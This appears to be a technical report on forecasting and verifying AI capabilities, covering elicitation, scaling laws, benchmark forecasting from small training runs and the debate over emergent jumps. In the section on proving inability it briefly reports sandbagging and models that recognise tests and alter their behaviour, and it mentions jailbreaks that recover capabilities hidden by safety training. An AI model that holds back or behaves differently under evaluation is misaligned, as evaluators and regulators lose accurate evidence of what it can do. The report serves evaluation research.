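# Predicting and verifying what an AI system can do when its abilities rise in jumps

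## What counts as a capability, a prediction and a verification

A capability of an AI system is what the system can achieve on a kind of task with a stated set of tools, amount of computing power and number of attempts. Predicting a capability means estimating it before the system exists, or at least before anyone has tested it. Verifying a claim about a capability means gathering evidence on the finished system that the claim holds. Developers need predictions to plan their safeguards, and regulators need verified claims to decide which systems call for stricter rules. Prediction and verification are harder because abilities often grow unevenly. A score can stay near zero through several generations of a system and then climb steeply, so old results are a poor guide to the next system.

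This report is mainly about large language models, which generate text, and agents, which combine a model with software that turns the model's outputs into actions, such as running a program.

### How developers make and test a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its core is a large mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ordinary software turns those scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them.

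Pretraining sets the parameters. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model assigns more probability to the token that really comes next. The average error over $N$ tokens is the pretraining loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. Lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Some developers report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$, here 4: the model is as uncertain as a guesser with four equally likely options.

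A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent, through further training on examples and through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model gives each output a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes a growing share of capability gains to post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

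Testers usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For an agent they also need a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, manages its memory and runs its actions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates why the scoring rule matters with an agent that may say it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A score also leaves out information. Once the best models get nearly everything right, testers call the benchmark saturated, because its scores no longer separate those models. Yet *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found signals of capability in the transcripts of such tests. In some domains, these signals were in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages.

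### Capability, score and propensity

A capability cannot be observed directly. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, treats it as a construct for which a benchmark can only gather indirect evidence. That evidence can understate or overstate what a model can do, and the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) collect cases of both in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. A better prompt can raise a model's score without changing the model, so the earlier failure did not mean that the ability was missing. Conversely, the language model BERT did well on tests of logical inference largely because three crude rules happened to give the right answers. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples that researchers built to defeat these rules. Similarly, GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard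 dataset of cause-and-effect pairs.

Harding and Sharadin therefore count a model as able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions (a prompt, a way of sampling tokens and so on), its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call this directedness "trying", without implying that the model wants anything. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, and rewording the original question should not. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would also get the original sum right, but would fail when the number changed. They concede that this check cannot distinguish two abilities that always yield the same outputs, and that it is unclear how much rewording takes a question outside what a model has memorised.

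A yes-or-no definition is too coarse for forecasting. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) separates performance-oriented evaluation, which stops at the score on a particular test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which estimates the underlying factor that causes scores to differ. The usual formula for the latter comes from item response theory, a branch of psychometrics:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

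Here $\theta$ is the system's capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how sharply the chance of success rises as $\theta$ passes $b$. The chance of success is one half when $\theta = b$, and it never falls as $\theta$ increases. If $a$ is large, the curve is close to a step, so a slow and steady rise in $\theta$ can produce a sudden rise in scores.

A propensity is what a system tends to do when nothing forces the choice, and for propensities more is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, imagine a model with a bias towards red that must pick the fuller of two pots of money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 200, only a strong bias spoils the choice. If the blue pot holds 101, the slightest bias does. Their formula makes success likely only while the propensity $\theta$ lies in a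 band between $b_l$ and $b_u$:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

with $A$ scaling the peak to 1. Remove the upper limit and the capability formula comes back. The researchers pushed six families of models towards a tendency or its opposite and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Capability and propensity together predicted better than either alone. To get a clear reading they had to build easy tasks, since on typical datasets other factors swamp the effect.

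*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) isolates propensity differently. An agent handles customers' requests, such as flight changes, under a policy that forbids some actions. The software does not enforce the policy, so the forbidden actions are always available, and the number of violations measures the agent's tendency to break the policy rather than its skill.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, also makes this distinction. It lists three separate sources of risk: capabilities such as offensive hacking, propensities such as a tendency to hallucinate, and affordances such as access to tools. The line between capabilities and propensities is not entirely clear, since the chapter lists a lack of reliable performance as a propensity, whereas Harding and Sharadin treat reliability as part of having an ability.

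### The conditions that belong to a claim

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that the claim "this model can do X" describes only a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of the elicitation, meaning the effort to get the model's best performance. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on certain agentic tasks than changing the model version. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists details a tester should record, including the system's name and version, whether the tester reached it through a raw programming interface or an assistant product, the settings, the tools, the budget of tokens or queries, the prompts and the metric.

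The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 2\%$, a hundred attempts give 87%. The 87% is the relevant figure for someone who can easily check each attempt, say by running a program to see whether it works, while the 2% applies to someone who has a single irreversible try. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) builds this into its definition of capability, sorting tasks by success probability under a compute budget into practically impossible, reliably solvable, and a high-variance region in between.

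A claim should also state whether it is about the bare model or the released system, which is the model together with the tools, limits and safeguards users receive with it. The released system may refuse a task that the model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that safety training masks capabilities that even actors with few resources can recover through jailbreaks (prompts that get around the training) or basic further training. Some developers keep low-refusal versions of their models purely for testing. The difference between what the system refuses and what the model cannot do becomes urgent if someone steals the parameters.

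### What developers know before and during training

A prediction has to specify the task, the conditions and an expected result, preferably with a range, before anyone takes the measurement. Signatories of the EU code must make a similar estimate of when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give it as a time range or a probability distribution.

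The earliest evidence is the specification: the number of parameters, the amount and kind of data, and the training compute. A standard model that uses every parameter on every token needs roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens come to about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Analysts can use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas, to turn these numbers into an expected loss, but the formulas do not directly show which tasks the model will manage. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission chapter warned that hundreds of models may exceed that threshold within a few years, far more than the handful at the frontier. Low compute can also mislead. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who exempt small training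 runs from the full assessment, except for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

During training, the developer can follow the loss continuously, on general text or on a specialised collection such as scientific papers, and may see it change before any benchmark is informative. The developer can also test checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, though a checkpoint without post-training may fail a benchmark merely because it does not follow instructions. Rising reward during reinforcement learning means that the model is getting higher scores from the grader on the training tasks, which can reflect a new skill or a flaw in the grader. The Frontier Model Forum calls the science of capability prediction nascent and considers it hard to extrapolate final capabilities from early snapshots.

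### Four axes along which a jump can occur

A jump is a rise in measured performance much steeper than the earlier trend. The term tells the reader little without saying what was increasing at the time, and there are four possibilities. The examples here are invented.

- Model size: a developer trains models of 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same data. On four-digit multiplication they score 1%, 2%, 2% and 45%.
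- Training time: during a single run, each weekly checkpoint converts about 5% of a list of chemical names into correct formulas. In the tenth week the figure is 60%.
- Compute at use: a finished model solves 10% of a set of logic puzzles whether it may write 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens on each. With 32,000 it has room to check its work, and it solves 55%.
- Successive releases: a company's assistant gains three points with each release on a test of spreadsheet work, and then thirty points in one release.

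Evidence of a jump on one of these axes does not carry over to the others. Between releases, a company may change the size, the data, the post-training and the harness all at once, so a jump between releases does not prove that size caused it. A jump can also occur without a new model, months after release, when a user decides to use more compute on each task. A jump on any axis does not establish emergence, which is the stronger claim, disputed by researchers, that an ability is absent in smaller models, appears in larger ones and could not have been extrapolated.

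### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

Harding and Sharadin define a model as having an ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. A tester can therefore show that a model has an ability by finding one such set, but showing that it lacks the ability would require ruling out every set, including those with prompts and tools that nobody has invented yet.

A single genuine success shows that the system can do that task, at least sometimes, under those conditions. A success is genuine if it didn't come from luck or copying. Luck matters because even a program that picks tokens at random has some chance of printing any given correct answer. The number of successes a tester should ask for depends on the stakes. A firm that wants to automate its bookkeeping needs reliability, while one genuine success at a dangerous task may be enough to worry about.

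Failures are weaker evidence. One failed item may reflect ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answers, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) cautions. Even fifty failures in fifty independent attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of nearly 6%. More attempts lower that figure, but no number of attempts with a poor harness can rule out success with a good one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a model that earlier cybersecurity tests had under-elicited. With a new harness called Project Naptime, the model could exploit 71% of the software vulnerabilities in the test at the first attempt, and all of them with several attempts. A model may also hold back during a test, which is called sandbagging. Some models can already tell a test from real use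 and alter their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that evaluations cannot set upper limits on capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) nevertheless lays out how a developer could argue that a system lacks a dangerous hacking ability, using documented elicitation, transcripts of individual runs and an independent review of both. The two positions can be partly reconciled if the claim of inability specifies how much effort went into eliciting the ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but admits that there is no clear point at which testers have done enough. The EU code requires testers to match the elicitation skills of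 the relevant misusers and the tools that the model will have in its expected use. Evaluations can then support a claim such as "people with this much skill and money, using the methods known today, could not get the system to do X". Such a claim is useful but becomes outdated, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat results as valid for a limited time.

### The order of the work

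Developers first use smaller training runs and earlier models to forecast what the new system will do. If a score then rises sharply, they have to find out whether the system changed that much or the test exaggerates a gradual change. They measure the finished system with realistic tools and compute and a realistic number of attempts, and look for abilities that those measurements missed or that the model held back. Only then can they state what the system can or cannot do, and under what conditions, and give the claim to outsiders to check. In practice the steps overlap. An unexpected result during training can prompt thorough testing long before the system is finished, and checks continue after release.

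## Forecasting a benchmark score from smaller training runs

Before training a large model for months, a developer can train several small ones by the same method, measure them and extrapolate the trend. Researchers call this set of small models a ladder. Ladders can predict pretraining loss very well, but they are much less reliable for scores on particular benchmarks, which are usually what the developer or a safety team wants to know.

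### From compute to loss

The usual scaling law for a model trained with $C$ operations is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. The rest, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, is avoidable loss, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. At $\alpha = 0.1$, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of it. The developer chooses the three constants that bring the curve closest to the ladder's losses, then puts the large run's compute into the formula to predict its loss.

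This assumes that every model makes good use of its compute. The same budget can buy a large model that reads few tokens or a small one that reads many, and either extreme is wasteful. Developers therefore often train several sizes at each budget and fit the curve to the best of them. A more detailed law keeps the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ apart:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

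Estimating the last two terms separately requires a ladder of small models with varied ratios of tokens to parameters. If every small model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, then $D = 20N$ and the last term is a constant times $N^{-\beta}$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, as they often are in fits, the last two terms have nearly the same shape and the data determine only their sum. The sum is good enough for forecasting a bigger model with the same ratio, but it is a poor basis for forecasting a small model trained on ten times the usual amount of text, which companies often want because small models are cheaper to run.

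OpenAI used the three-constant law to predict GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the curve to the losses of smaller models on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very close to GPT-4's actual loss, although no model in the fit had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise.

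### From loss to accuracy

A loss forecast does not tell the developer how many maths problems the model will solve. The two-step forecast gets there through a soft metric, a continuous score that keeps improving while the share of right answers is still near zero. For a task with written solutions the soft metric can be bits per byte,

$$x = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t} \log_2 p(y_t \mid \text{problem}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

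where $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a correct solution and $B$ is its length in bytes. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes models with different vocabularies comparable. To see why $x$ can move when accuracy does not, imagine a solution with five steps. If a model raises its chance of getting each step right from 10% to 30%, its chance of getting all five right goes from 0.001% to about 0.24%. A test with a few hundred problems would probably show zero both times.

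The first step fits the scaling law to $x$ instead of the general loss. The second fits a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $\sigma$ from the item response formula, that turns $x$ into accuracy. Here is an invented case in which both fits happen to be exactly right:

$$x(C) = 0.50 + 0.80\left(\frac{C}{10^{18}}\right)^{-0.12}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \sigma\big(12(0.70 - x)\big).$$

| Training compute (operations) | Soft metric $x$ | Accuracy |
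|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 1.30 | 0.1% |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.11 | 0.8% |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.96 | 4% |
| $10^{23}$ (the planned model) | 0.70 | 50% |

From the accuracies alone, few people would guess 50%. The soft metric falls smoothly all the way.

The sigmoid also magnifies errors in $x$, most of all in the range where the ability emerges. An error of 0.02 changes the predicted accuracy by less than 1 point at $x = 1.0$, where the curve is still nearly flat, but by about 6 points at $x = 0.70$, where it is steepest.

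Leaving out the constant $E$ can badly distort the forecast. A pure power law, $x = A\,C^{-\alpha}$, drawn through the smallest and largest models of the invented ladder misses the middle one by only about 0.01, which a developer could easily take for noise. But the curve falls toward zero instead of levelling off at 0.50, so it gives $x = 0.61$ for the planned model and an accuracy of 75%.

The second step is also difficult if every small model in the ladder scores near zero. Their accuracies then all lie on the flat lower end of the sigmoid, and many different sigmoids fit them about equally well, so the developer needs other evidence to tell where the steep part begins.

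### Delphi, a forecast that outsiders can check

Marin, a team that trains language models in the open, built its Delphi suite for this kind of forecasting. Delphi consists of models trained with compute budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations, a recipe that gives a full set of training settings for any budget, and a scaling law that predicts the larger models' results from those of the smaller ones.

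The recipe matters because settings that suit a small model can work badly for a large one, and a badly tuned large model will not fall on the small models' curve. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Part of Delphi's rule multiplies it by $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ is a reference amount of 2.5 billion. If nothing else changes, training on ten times as many tokens roughly halves the learning rate.

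The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin pre-registered its forecast of the final loss, recording it before the result was known, so nobody could adjust the formula afterwards to match. The fit used 300 times less compute than the run, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. This is a strong result, but it covers only the final loss of a single run.

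The team made another such forecast for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the pre-registered loss as 2.252. The run reportedly did better than that, so the forecast was too high.

Marin uses the two-step method on the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school maths problems in words). It expects accuracies to stay near chance below about $10^{21}$ operations, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Because the sigmoid is flat in this range, Marin fits the second step to other models that already score well, including Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

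van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, re-ran the GSM8K forecast on ten of the Delphi models. The largest one solves about 26% of the problems. When both steps used only the small Delphi models, the forecast was essentially a flat line at zero and missed the largest model by 16 to 24 points, however many rungs went into the fit. When they added Marin's eleven outside models to the second step, the sigmoid fitted well. The weak point was then the first step. Once they held out enough of the larger Delphi models, the extrapolated bits per byte were slightly wrong, and since the largest model sits close to the steepest part of the sigmoid, the accuracy forecast was badly wrong.

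This is compatible with the 0.2% result because general loss is averaged over a lot of varied text, whereas this soft metric comes from the solutions to 256 maths problems. Measurements of the metric are also slightly uncertain. The team's values differed from Marin's for the same models by 0.84% on average and 2.09% at worst, because the selection of problems and the prompt details were different. On the invented sigmoid above, a 2% error at the steepest point changes the predicted accuracy by about 4 points.

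van Adrichem and colleagues also object that a developer at the frontier has no stronger outside models to borrow. This seems right, and it means that Marin's fix is unavailable for the forecasts that matter most for safety. Their own remedy is to give the small models part of the solution, so that they score above zero.

Before trusting any such forecast, a developer can test the method by hiding the largest training runs and predicting their results from the smaller ones. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about continuing the training of Delphi models on other data, lets the reader do this. Predictions for the runs at $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations get worse without the largest of the small models, and the fit collapses as more runs are removed.

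### Skipping the soft metric

Another option is to fit accuracy directly to compute, as OpenAI did in its 2023 forecast for GPT-4 on HumanEval. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the fit cannot include a problem that some small model never solves. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. It reported that most predictions were close. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

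Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested a very similar law much more broadly. For accuracy $Q$ they use

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale $Q$ so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The law gives an S-shaped curve with only two constants. If $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, each tenfold increase in compute halves $-\log Q$, so a model that scores 10% would rise to 32%, then 56%, then 75%.

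The researchers trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and evaluated them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula, which allows the trend to bend once, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the evidence for preferring the law is weaker than the averages suggest.

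They extended the law in two ways. One version has separate terms for parameters and tokens, like the detailed loss law, and its error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. The other predicts the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a HumanEval problem succeeds, with an error of 2.8 points. All these formulas assume that a perfect score is possible, which is false when a benchmark's answer key contains errors, so they also give a variant with a lower ceiling.

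Krajewski and colleagues argue that the two-step method compounds the errors of its two fits, and they report that the direct law extrapolates better on their data. That is plausible in their setting, but they fit only runs that score at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores are too noisy. When every run in a ladder scores near zero, the direct law has no data to fit, while the soft metric still changes. They also extrapolated 6.7-fold, compared with 300-fold for Delphi, so their small errors are not directly comparable with the large ones on Delphi.

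The two GSM8K results also show how much scores depend on the training data. A tenth of Krajewski's training text was worked mathematics. The absolute and relative errors on GSM8K imply that Krajewski's held-out models scored roughly 58%, with less than half the compute of the Delphi model that scored 26%. Prompts and grading may account for some of this difference. Still, a curve of accuracy against compute applies only to the training recipe it was fitted to, and it would mislead a developer who had changed the data.

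### Letting a trained model do the forecasting

All of these methods commit the forecaster to a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to continue the accuracy curves of other models. They gave it 144 publicly available training runs, each with results on 66 tasks. NeuNeu makes its forecast from a run's accuracies so far and the probabilities that the partly trained model gives to individual words of a validation text. The average loss would hide differences between those probabilities, because it can be the same for a model that is mediocre on every word and one that is excellent on most words but terrible on a few.

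NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points. A logistic curve that predicts accuracy from loss, the second half of a two-step forecast, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The logistic curve's error was about four times as large on model families outside its training data as on new runs of familiar ones. NeuNeu's error increased less, including on a 7-billion-parameter model with a partly different architecture. NeuNeu's 80% prediction range contained the true accuracy 77.6% of the time.

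NeuNeu needs data from the first 20% of the run it forecasts, whereas the logistic curve uses none of that run's accuracies. On MMLU, the logistic curve's error was 3.6 points. A version of NeuNeu given only the accuracies, without word probabilities, had an error of 2.1 points, and the full version had an error of 2.0. Nearly all the gain on that benchmark therefore came from the run's early accuracies. By the time NeuNeu can make its forecast, the developer has chosen the data and the model size and used a fifth of the compute. The forecast can still help a safety team prepare for the finished model, but it comes too late to inform the decision to start the run.

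Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, found the same advantage for loss. They gave records of past training runs to TabPFN, a general-purpose model for predicting missing values in tables, without training it further. On seven larger Delphi runs, adding the first 20% of the run cut the error on the rest by 56%. They then tested TabPFN on the Marin Hero Run, which was still training a model with about 535 billion parameters. On 25 August 2026 they froze a forecast based on four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, the forecast's average error was 0.022, against 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law, which used only the four smaller runs. Without the start of the large run, TabPFN's error was 0.079, worse than that of Marin's law. The comparison covers only the first 14.6% of training, and Li and Liu settled the scoring rules after two of the measurements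 had arrived.

TabPFN can also forecast accuracy before a run starts. Given the benchmark results of smaller models, it predicted the average score over ten tasks for models of 750 million to 1 billion parameters with an error of 1.6 points, but it underestimated the best of them. It extrapolated much less far than Delphi did, and the smaller models were trained on the same datasets as the larger ones.

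Forecasts from formulas also need ranges that reflect their uncertainty, and the standard ranges tend to be too narrow. The textbook calculation assumes that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a bell curve. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, ranges meant to contain the loss of larger models 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time.

### Why most tasks in one re-analysis did not scale predictably

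Despite the results so far, there are good reasons to doubt that a decent method is enough to forecast benchmark scores to within a few points. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, accuracy fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend.

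They also found that the choice of validation text, on which testers measure the loss, can change which models look better at a given loss. They had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better at a given loss when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was program code. This is probably because RedPajama contains code and C4 has hardly any, so training on RedPajama lowers a model's loss on code without improving its CoQA score correspondingly. A C4 model with the same loss on code would then score higher on CoQA.

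The shape of the curve also varies between studies. Ten of the tasks appeared in a separate study that used some of the same training data, and three of them showed quite different trends there. CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

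These findings can be true alongside an average error of 2 points partly because of how Lourie and colleagues define "predictable". They require something close to a straight line between accuracy and a simple transformation of the loss, so a task that stays flat and then climbs counts as irregular, even if a sigmoid would describe it well. The 39% is therefore not the share of tasks that the best method could forecast. But a sigmoid that describes a finished curve may not help to forecast it, as the Delphi forecast from small models alone shows. Neither a sigmoid nor Krajewski's law can represent accuracy that rises and then falls.

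The studies also used different tasks and models. Krajewski's team used twelve popular benchmarks, dropped scores near chance and kept the training method fixed. The 46 tasks include more obscure ones, and the reversals appear in comparisons between models trained on different data. Averaging across problems also makes the trend smoother. On HumanEval, OpenAI saw a smooth overall trend for GPT-4, although larger models could do worse on individual problems.

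My reading can't account for all 28 irregular tasks, since many are irregular within a single study. It is safer to conclude that predictability depends on the combination of task, training recipe and range of scale. A developer has to demonstrate it each time by plotting the data and predicting the largest models' scores from those of the smaller ones. Even when this test succeeds, the trend can break beyond the largest model tested. Lourie and colleagues limit their claim to current practice and acknowledge that better techniques may make these forecasts routine.

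### Forecasting reinforcement learning

The two-step method does not transfer easily from pretraining to post-training. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried the scaling law for bits per byte on four families of post-trained models from Alibaba and Google, and found the trend much less clean than on Delphi. In three of the four, the fitted constant $E$ was zero, the lowest value they allowed, which suggests that the data could not determine it. The method fails on such families, but with only five or six models in each, the exact reason is unclear.

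Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, forecast reinforcement learning without a soft metric. They follow the pass rate $R$, the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of training, and fit

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ the pass rate before it starts, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which half the gain has been reached, and $b$ the steepness of the curve. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). In the largest, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. They also found that some choices of method raise the ceiling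 while others mostly change how quickly the model approaches it, so a method that is ahead early can end up behind.

This is a real forecast, but a much more modest one than Delphi's. It extends a single run twofold, on problems of the same kind as the training problems, and does not go from small models to a large one. It also depends on the run having passed its early stage. While $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula reduces to

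$$R(C) - R_0 \approx \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{\,b}}\;C^{b},$$

and a low ceiling that the model will reach soon produces the same early curve as a high ceiling that it will reach late. Until the curve starts to bend, the developer can't tell from it how good the model will become.

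## Testing whether a jump is real

When a score stays near zero for several model sizes and then climbs steeply, the models' ability may have risen suddenly, or the scoring may have made a gradual improvement look sudden. The smaller models may also have been capable of learning the skill but, by chance, didn't. Developers need to know which explanation is right because it affects how well they can use the next small models to predict what larger ones will do.

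### Three explanations of the same curve

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard account of emergence. In this account, performance on an emergent ability stays close to random until models reach some critical size, then rises well above random, and nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models. On a test of short sums and products, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

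Wei and colleagues' best example is Word in Context, a test of understanding what a word means in a sentence. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed. But Wei and colleagues don't regard the size at which an ability appears as fixed. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because of better training data.

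Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attribute the jump to the scoring. They argue that a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size, but an all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look sudden. The jump looks even sharper when the test set is too small to detect very low success rates, or when too few large models are tested. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his coauthors conclude only that emergent abilities may not be a fundamental property of scaling.

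In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues accept that individual models show jumps in ability but doubt that reaching a particular size causes them. They argue that each training run either learns the skill or fails to, and that the probability of learning it rises smoothly with model size. Published graphs usually hide this because they show only one run per size.

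Suppose the probability of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive model sizes, and that a run scores 80% if it learns the skill and 0% otherwise. A developer who trains one model per size has about a one-in-three chance of seeing scores of 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, which looks like emergence. The developer also has nearly a one-in-ten chance of seeing 0%, 80%, 0% and 80%. The average scores over many runs at each size would be 8%, 24%, 48% and 72%.

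Part of the dispute is over what "emergent" means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that some researchers call any property emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it, which need not involve a jump. The most useful definition for testing is in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024), which treats emergence as a property of a model family, task, metric and prompt together. A tester can then change one of these at a time and see whether the jump remains. It makes sense to start with checks that need only existing models and leave those that need new training runs until last.

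### Rescoring with a soft metric

Suppose a correct answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^{L}, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} = L(1-p).$$

For a ten-token answer, the two scores behave very differently:

| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
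| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy on each part of an answer from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors per answer but adds less than 3 points to the exact-match rate, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds about 56 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped when they scored by exact match. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. For multiple-choice questions, they used LaMDA's results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The usual score is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared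 difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct option.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92% of the jumps earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score. This is limited evidence that the metrics caused the jumps, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. The figure also doesn't mean that 92% of the jumps would disappear if the answers were rescored with a different metric.

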